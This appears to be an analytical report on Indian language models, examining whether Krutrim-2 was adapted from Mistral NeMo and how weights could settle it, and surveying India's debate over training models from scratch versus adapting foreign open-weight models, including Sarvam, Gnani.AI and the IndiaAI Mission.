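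I would not read every row as an effect of added pre-training, because Krutrim released only the fine-tuned version of its model. Most of the gain on IFEval probably comes from fine-tuning. The HumanEval result, which the table leaves out, looks unreliable. On this programming test, which allows ten attempts at each problem, Krutrim reports 0.80 for its new model, 0.23 for Mistral NeMo and exactly zero for Krutrim-1. A zero after ten attempts suggests that the test software was rejecting the format of the answers.

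Krutrim also created BharatBench, a set of tests for Indian languages and culture, and reports that Krutrim-2 ranks in the top three on five of the seven tasks. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that no Indic benchmark is in common use among the major Indian developers, so outsiders can't easily compare this result with those of rival models. However, *BHRAM-IL* (2025), a test of hallucinations in Indian languages developed outside the company, runs Krutrim-2 and Mistral NeMo on the same questions.

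Krutrim's own researchers have put some trust in the model. For the paper on synthetic data, Manoj and colleagues had people rate the output of several models in each of ten Indian languages, then used Krutrim-2 to write text directly in seven of them.

### How a comparison of weights would settle the question

Krutrim-2 and Mistral NeMo are both open-weight models of the same shape, which makes this one of the easier cases to test. An investigator could proceed as follows:

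1. Download Krutrim-2 and the base version of Mistral NeMo, and convert both to the same number format.
2. Pair each grid of weights in one model with the grid in the same position in the other.
3. Compute the correlation between the paired numbers. One attention grid has 5,120 × 4,096 weights, or about 21 million. For two models that started from different random weights, the correlation should be within about 0.001 of zero. If one model descends from the other, it should be far higher, even after long further training.
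4. Compare the opening tables row by row, provided that the vocabularies match. Mistral designed Tekken to handle Korean and Arabic well, and Krutrim's data presumably contained little of either. If Krutrim-2's rows for Korean tokens still point in nearly the same direction as Mistral's, it inherited them.
5. Run the same calculations on a known descendant of Mistral NeMo and on an unrelated model, to see what related and unrelated pairs look like.

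A developer who wanted to hide a model's origin could reorder the weights so that step 3 failed. Chen and colleagues use a measure that such reordering doesn't change. For each grid, they square all the weights, add them up and take the square root. Mistral NeMo has 40 layers with seven main grids in each, so this gives seven lists of 40 numbers. They correlate each list with its counterpart from the other model and average the results. In their tests, pairs with a common base scored high on this measure and on the three older methods they tried, but those pairs had diverged only through fine-tuning and similar late training. Hundreds of billions of tokens of further pre-training would change the weights more, which is why the known descendant in step 5 matters.

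Tests that use only a model's answers are less suited to this case. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, built such a test with a controlled error rate. When 50 candidates included two true ancestors, it found both in 96% of cases and named 2.1 models on average. But they tried it only on models of up to 3 billion weights, a quarter the size of Krutrim-2. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *TokenPrint*, compared the most likely next words of 32 models on 250 questions. Their method ranked the true base in the top two candidates for all five derived models, but first for only one. They also found that models trained on identical data without sharing any weights resembled each other more (0.48) than fine-tuned models resembled their bases (0.39). A high score for Krutrim-2 and Mistral NeMo could therefore come from similar training data.

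Nobody appears to have published a comparison of Krutrim-2's weights with Mistral NeMo's.

### Licences

Mistral AI and NVIDIA released Mistral NeMo under Apache 2.0, an open-source licence that lets anyone change the model, sell it and release the result under other terms. Krutrim released Krutrim-2 under its own Krutrim Community License. If Krutrim-2 contains Mistral's weights, Krutrim did not need to ask permission to use them, but Apache 2.0 required it to include a copy of the licence, keep existing notices and mark the files it changed. These duties would not apply if Krutrim copied only the architecture. Krutrim was entitled to use Mistral's model either way, so the dispute is about how it describes its work.

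### The "repackaging" charge and the Kruti assistant

When Krutrim released the model, Aggarwal was more modest than he had been at the launch of Krutrim-1. He conceded on X that the company was still far from global benchmarks, though it had made good progress in a year.

The best-known accusation of that spring concerned Krutrim's hosting of Meta's Llama 4 models, not Krutrim-2. In April 2025 Aggarwal announced that Krutrim was among the first companies in the world to host Llama 4 on Indian servers, at 7 to 17 rupees per million tokens. He argued that technological independence "requires not just building our own models" but also the infrastructure to run them. Business Today's *'Entire offering is just a repackaging'* (2025) reports that the entrepreneur Aaditya Aanand replied that an intern with a good PC could do the same, that Google and OpenAI offered models for less than 10 rupees,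 and that Krutrim was only renting out other people's work locally. It reports no reply from Krutrim. Aanand was right that hosting a model is not the same as building one, but Aggarwal had presented Llama 4 as Meta's model, so the criticism was about the value of a cloud service and is not evidence about the origin of Krutrim-2.

Krutrim's *Say hello to Kruti* introduced a consumer assistant in 2025 as the successor to the company's chatbot, which the company acknowledged had hallucinations and a short memory. Kruti uses other developers' open models as well as Krutrim's own, so its answers are poor evidence about Krutrim-2.

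### The turn to cloud services

By May 2026 Krutrim had turned to cloud services, renting out computing power and access to models. Earlier that year it showed infrastructure based on the GB200 at the India AI Impact Summit. Envisioning calls this a demonstration of "indigenous AI hardware capabilities", although the GB200 is an NVIDIA product.

The company's researchers kept working on data and tools for a new model until at least late 2025. Manoj and colleagues produced 540 billion tokens of synthetic text in ten Indian languages, enough for a substantial share of a pre-training run. *MUTANT* (2025) describes a new tokenizer that first learns pieces of words and then whole phrases, such as "in the morning". Such a tokenizer is most useful to a team that plans to train new weights. Shravan could not find the tokenizer for download in May 2026.

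Krutrim has not released a successor to Krutrim-2, and the comparative assessment of August 2026 still listed it as Krutrim's model. Few people seem to use it. The Indian government's model repository showed 33 downloads on a page that Krutrim last updated in November 2026.

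## India's argument over training from scratch or adapting foreign models

Indian entrepreneurs, investors and officials have argued since 2023 over whether the country should train its own language models from scratch or adapt foreign open-weight models. Krutrim said it had trained Krutrim-1 from scratch, and it very probably made Krutrim-2 by adapting a foreign model. In June 2023 the investor Rajan Anandan asked Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, whether a small Indian team with $10 million could build a serious foundation model. Altman answered that it was hopeless to compete with OpenAI at building such models, but that Indians should try anyway.

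Most Indian developers adapted foreign models. Vivek Raghavan and Pratyush Kumar founded Sarvam AI in 2023, and its first release came that December, a Hindi model built on Meta's Llama 2.

### Nilekani's case for adapting open models

The best-known advocate of this approach is Nandan Nilekani, who co-founded the IT company Infosys and led the creation of Aadhaar, India's digital identity system. In October 2024 he said India's goal should not be to build one more large language model. He argued that Silicon Valley companies could spend the billions to build them, and Indians could use those models to generate training data and quickly build small models for Indian needs. He wanted India to lead the world in uses of AI, and he thought large sums were better spent on computing infrastructure than on foundation models.

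This argument is mainly about the size and purpose of models. A small model trained from scratch on Indian data would be consistent with it, and Sarvam released one that same month, Sarvam-1, which had 2 billion weights and covered ten Indian languages and English.

In January 2025, Aravind Srinivas, the head of the AI search company Perplexity, said Nilekani was wrong to steer Indians away from learning to train models, and that India needed to both train its own models and build on existing ones. DeepSeek's success that month could be used to support either man's position. Its low reported training cost suggested that a country without Silicon Valley's budgets could train a strong model, while its weights were free for anyone to download and adapt.

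Some still argue that India should concentrate on applying AI. Bordoloi (2026), in *Sarvam AI Offers Chinese Models*, argues that the race to build the largest models is too expensive and too fast for a newcomer. Bordoloi thinks India should follow the example of its services companies, which built on the internet without reinventing the network or the computer.

### What adaptation gained and lost in one experiment

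The team mentioned earlier that added 32,000 Indic tokens to an NVIDIA model worked at the Indian voice-AI company Gnani.AI. The model, Nemotron-3-Nano, has 31.75 billion weights but uses only about 3.3 billion of them for each token. *In-Place Indic Tokenizer Expansion and Continual Pretraining of Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B* describes the work:

1. The team gave each new token a row in the opening table, starting from the average of the rows for the old pieces it replaced.
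2. They trained only the new rows, on about 3 billion tokens. In an early attempt, a setting called weight decay, which shrinks weights slightly at every step, also changed the old rows that were supposed to stay fixed. English scores fell almost to the level of guessing, although the training error looked normal.
3. They then trained the whole model on 974.5 billion tokens of mixed English and Indic text.
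4. They continued with 194.9 billion tokens of higher-quality text.
5. They finished with about 100 billion tokens of long documents.

The team tested the model before step 3's training and again after step 4. The scores are percentages.

| Test | Original model | After step 4 |
|---|---|---|
| MILU (knowledge, Indian languages) | 40.6 | 53.5 |
| ARC-Challenge-Indic (science questions) | 35.2 | 48.2 |
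| BharatMath (mathematics) | 30.0 | 39.7 |
| IndicMMLU-Pro (harder knowledge questions) | 14.4 | 20.0 |
| MMLU (knowledge, English) | 78.5 | 75.1 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder knowledge questions, English) | 64.8 | 55.4 |
| HellaSwag (everyday reasoning, English) | 85.6 | 83.7 |

The gains in Indian languages are large, though 20% on IndicMMLU-Pro is still poor when guessing gets about 10%. The loss of 9.4 points on MMLU-Pro is serious, and the team had already tried to limit it. They compared four learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the model's weights. The highest rate gave the best predictions on their mostly Indic test text, but they chose one a tenth as high because it preserved English best.

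Adapting a model doesn't have to weaken its English this much. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes training a larger model, with 120 billion weights, on an extra 100 billion tokens, only a tenth of which were Indic text. The model's MILU score rose from 72.5 to 77.9 and its score on mathematics problems in Indian languages from 72.7 to 82.5, and NVIDIA saw no losses in English. But NVIDIA could fill the other nine tenths with the same mix of text it had just used to train the model, and outside developers often don't have that mix.

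The larger NVIDIA model scored 72.5 on MILU before this Indic stage, while Gnani.AI's model scored 53.5 after training on more than a trillion tokens. The two teams may have run the test differently, and one model is almost four times the size of the other. Even so, I suspect that starting from a stronger model often matters more than training longer on Indic text.

The experiment also shows how cheap adaptation can be. At the speed of a trial run on 128 chips, training on all 1.27 trillion tokens would take roughly 31,000 chip-hours, or about $62,000 at the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed. NVIDIA had pre-trained the original model on about 25 trillion tokens, so repeating that from scratch would take some 20 times as much chip time. The adaptation took less than a third of the computation of Krutrim-1, by the rule of six operations per token for each weight in use. The adapted model scores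 75% on MMLU, compared with about 50% for Krutrim-1. Part of that difference comes from three years of general progress in training methods, but a developer who adapts a recent model benefits from that progress without having to reproduce it.

### The case for training from scratch

One argument for training from scratch is that it gives developers control over what the model learns. Jain and Thakur, policy staff in the office of the Indian government's principal scientific adviser, write in a 2026 white paper that foreign models may under-represent Indian languages and cultures, and that any bias in a foundation model spreads to every application built on it. Continued pre-training can reduce such biases, but it doesn't reveal what the original data contained.

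The shortage of original text in Indian languages makes such control harder to achieve. To address the shortage, NVIDIA produced 2.83 trillion tokens of Indic text, mostly by having Google's Gemma 4 translate English documents, and is releasing the collection to other developers. An Indian company could use it to train a model from random weights, but the model would learn largely from English documents that a Google model had translated.

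Control over the tokenizer used to be a strong reason to train a model from scratch, but it is a weaker one now that Gnani.AI has cut the average number of tokens per word by more than a third while keeping the original vocabulary. Many Indians type their languages in Latin letters, which the expanded tokenizer still handles badly. A Tamil word takes an average of 2.31 tokens in Tamil script and 5.96 in Latin letters. The tokenizer also has no new tokens specifically for Odia, Punjabi, Urdu or Nepali, although all four were in the training text.

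Srinivas's argument about skills is stronger. A team that pre-trains a model has to choose the data, design the tokenizer and keep a long training run stable, and it can use that experience on the next model. A team that adapts a model learns some of the same skills, as the trouble with weight decay shows, but gets no practice in training from random weights. How much expertise India gains also depends on how many people get to do this work.

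The argument also concerns security of supply. A foreign company can cut off access to a model it provides over the internet, but not to weights an Indian company has already downloaded, because those run without any connection to the developer. The licence could still cause legal trouble. Apache 2.0, which covers Mistral NeMo, grants its copyright permission irrevocably to anyone who keeps to its terms, while Meta's licence for Llama lets Meta end the permission of a user who breaks the terms. The foreign supplier's main power is therefore over future models. If Chinese and American developers stopped publishing weights, Indian companies could keep adapting the last ones released, but these would gradually fall behind newer models.

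Training from scratch reduces dependence on foreign models, but it takes more computation than adapting an existing model and so increases dependence on foreign chips. 观察者网's *印度AI公司：我们优势很大，有能力赶上中美* (2026), a Chinese report on a Financial Times interview with Raghavan, notes that Sarvam's servers still depend on American semiconductors. If the United States stopped selling new chips to India, those already there would keep working, but a company planning to train ever larger models needs a steady supply.

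### Raghavan's warning of a "digital colony"

Raghavan made the political case in a speech in Bengaluru in November 2026, reported in Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026). He said Indians should not be proud that their country is the largest user of ChatGPT, because they were "exporting data and importing intelligence". A hundred years earlier, India had been a colony that exported cotton and imported cloth. When Indians use a foreign service, their questions leave the country and help improve the foreign model, which then attracts more users.

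The warning applies much more to foreign services than to foreign weights. If an Indian company runs a Chinese or American open-weight model on its own servers, users' data stays in India, just as it would with a model trained from scratch. Raghavan made this point that week to defend Sarvam's new service, Token Factory, which sells access to models running on Indian servers. According to Bordoloi, six of its eight models were Chinese and one was Sarvam's own.

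Many Indians were angry that Sarvam, a leading advocate of AI independence, was selling Chinese models. In Business Standard's *Sarvam faces backlash for offering Chinese AI models on its platform* (2026), Kumar replies that Sarvam still builds models for India and that selling tokens helps pay for this. Bordoloi defends the business but complains that public money is subsidising chips that mostly run Chinese models. Raghavan answers that private investors paid for all the chips behind Token Factory.

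A sovereign model usually means one that a country can build, run and change without depending on foreign suppliers. India can run and change an adapted open-weight model, but only training from scratch shows that it can also build one. The disagreement with Nilekani is largely about how much that ability is worth.

### Sarvam's route from Mistral to its own models

Sarvam has tried both approaches. It adapted Llama 2 in 2023 and trained Sarvam-1 from scratch in 2024. In May 2025 it released Sarvam-M, a model with 24 billion weights, and said openly that it had started from Mistral Small. Sarvam reported average gains of about 20% over Mistral's model on tests in Indian languages.

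The government chose Sarvam to build a large Indian model a month before the company released Sarvam-M, so expectations were high. Deedy Das, an investor at the American firm Menlo Ventures, called the release embarrassing. He pointed out that the model had only 23 downloads in two days, while one by two Korean students had about 200,000 in a month. Sarvam presented Sarvam-M as a step towards sovereign AI and published its training method for others to use. Sridhar Vembu, the founder of the software company Zoho, defended the model, saying that successful products are rarely instant hits.

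Two days of downloads are a poor measure of a model, and the Korean model generated speech, so it served a different market. Das had a better point in asking why a company of Sarvam's standing had chosen a modest improvement to someone else's model as its flagship.

In February 2026 Sarvam presented two much larger models, with 30 billion and 105 billion weights. Jain and Thakur describe the larger one as trained from scratch. Dhruvaraj (2026), in *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?*, says the same of Sarvam's models in general and reports that the company released both new models under an open-source licence. Sarvam is now building a model with more than a trillion weights, which Raghavan wants for coding, cybersecurity and other work that he thinks small models can't do.

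### How Sarvam's models score and sell

Business Today's *The Cheapest AI in the World Is Indian* (2026) counted 257 models on sale worldwide in August 2026, two of them Indian. The headline also calls Indian AI the weakest.

Sarvam released an upgraded version of its 105B model on 22 November. *印度 Sarvam AI 發表升級版開源模型 單張顯卡即可運行* (葉, 2026) reports that, in Sarvam's tests, the model's average score on eight benchmarks for conversational agents rose from 42.6 in February to 73.9, and its score for Indian languages rose from 30.1 to 79.1. Sarvam also cut the price from $0.44 to $0.15 per million tokens. The model uses about 10.3 billion of its weights for each token, and a compressed copy of 65 gigabytes fits on a single graphics card, so a bank or government office could run it on its own premises.

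Kanchwala reports in *India's Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model* that Sarvam compares the new version to Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which is from Google's cheapest line of models. That is respectable for a young company but well short of the frontier. Since the model's size stayed the same, I would guess that much of the improvement came from later stages of training, which a company can also apply to an adapted model.

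Dhruvaraj reports that Sarvam's revenue rose from ₹15 million in the 2025 financial year to ₹451 million in 2026. Indian consumers spent about ₹1.13 billion on ChatGPT between April and June 2026, two and a half times Sarvam's revenue for the whole year. ChatGPT had 330 million monthly users in India in May, Gemini had 229 million and Claude 72 million. Sarvam sells mainly to companies and public bodies. For example, its software provides voice services for Aadhaar in ten languages. The consumer figures therefore reflect the size of its rivals more than direct competition for customers.

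Demand for foreign models is strong even among Sarvam's customers. Business Standard reports that Sarvam was processing more than 450 billion tokens a day with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by the time it opened Token Factory to developers. This supports Nilekani's expectation that Indian companies would build on foreign models.

### What the IndiaAI Mission asks for

The government's main programme is the IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024 with about ₹104 billion over five years. IndiaAI, the government unit that runs the Mission, invited proposals for foundation models on 30 January 2025, ten days after DeepSeek released R1. It wrote that it wanted "indigenous AI models" trained on Indian datasets. Applicants could propose a large or a small model. IndiaAI had received 506 proposals by the end of April.

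The call does not define "indigenous" or require training from scratch. Applicants submit a proposed architecture and training method, a plan for obtaining data, a timeline and a budget, according to the text printed in the newspaper Janmabhumi. Experts then judge the team, the approach, the likely uses and the cost. The developer keeps the intellectual property but must give the government a permanent licence for public use.

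At a question session for applicants in February 2025, Abhishek Singh, a senior official at the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, said a proposed model "can be built on existing open-source AI models" if the applicant could convince the experts, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Will Have Full Autonomy To Use Models Backed By IndiaAI Mission*. A later Outlook Business article described the Mission's funding as support for models built "from the ground up", which is stricter than the call itself. Readers therefore can't tell from the word "indigenous" whether a Mission model's developer trained it from scratch.

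The Mission chose four companies in its first round, including Sarvam and Gnani.AI, and eight more teams in September 2025. Kotak Neo's *Government Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models Under IndiaAI Mission* reports that the Mission was supporting 20 proposals by July 2026 and that five models had been released. The project it supports at Gnani.AI is a speech model, so the company's adaptation of Nemotron is not an example of the Mission paying for a foreign base model.

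BharatGen, a consortium led by the public university IIT Bombay, is the main academic project. It says it trained its first text model, Param-1, from scratch. Param-1 has 2.9 billion weights and works in English and Hindi. *BharatGen AI To Complete Text Models In 22 Indian Languages This Month* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that a minister told parliament in February 2026 that BharatGen would finish text models for all 22 of India's officially recognised languages that month. IMPRI's *From Proposals to Products* lists BharatGen's larger Param2, with 17 billion weights, among the models launched by then.

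The Mission helps mostly by paying for computing. Its support for Sarvam is worth ₹2.47 billion (roughly $27 million), according to the government information note *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (PIB, 2026). On the Mission's general terms, Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* reports that the government covers the whole computing cost of training a foundation model, but another PIB note puts the share at up to 25%.

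Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, criticise how the Mission divides this money. They cite the news site ThePrint, which found that builders of foundation models had received about 83% of the computing subsidies approved by early October 2026, and researchers and students 0.8%. This weakens the argument about skills, because a programme meant to teach India how to train models has given very little computing to the people who are learning.

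On 4 November 2026 the news agency IANS reported on two new models in *IndiaAI Mission releases 2 indigenous AI foundation models* (2026). Soket's EKA-1 covers English and India's 22 official languages and is meant for mathematics, coding and agentic tasks. ZenteiQ's Dhīr comes in versions with 2 billion and 5 billion weights, small enough to run on a phone without an internet connection, which is close to what Nilekani had recommended. The announcement called both models indigenous but did not mention whether their developers had trained them from scratch.
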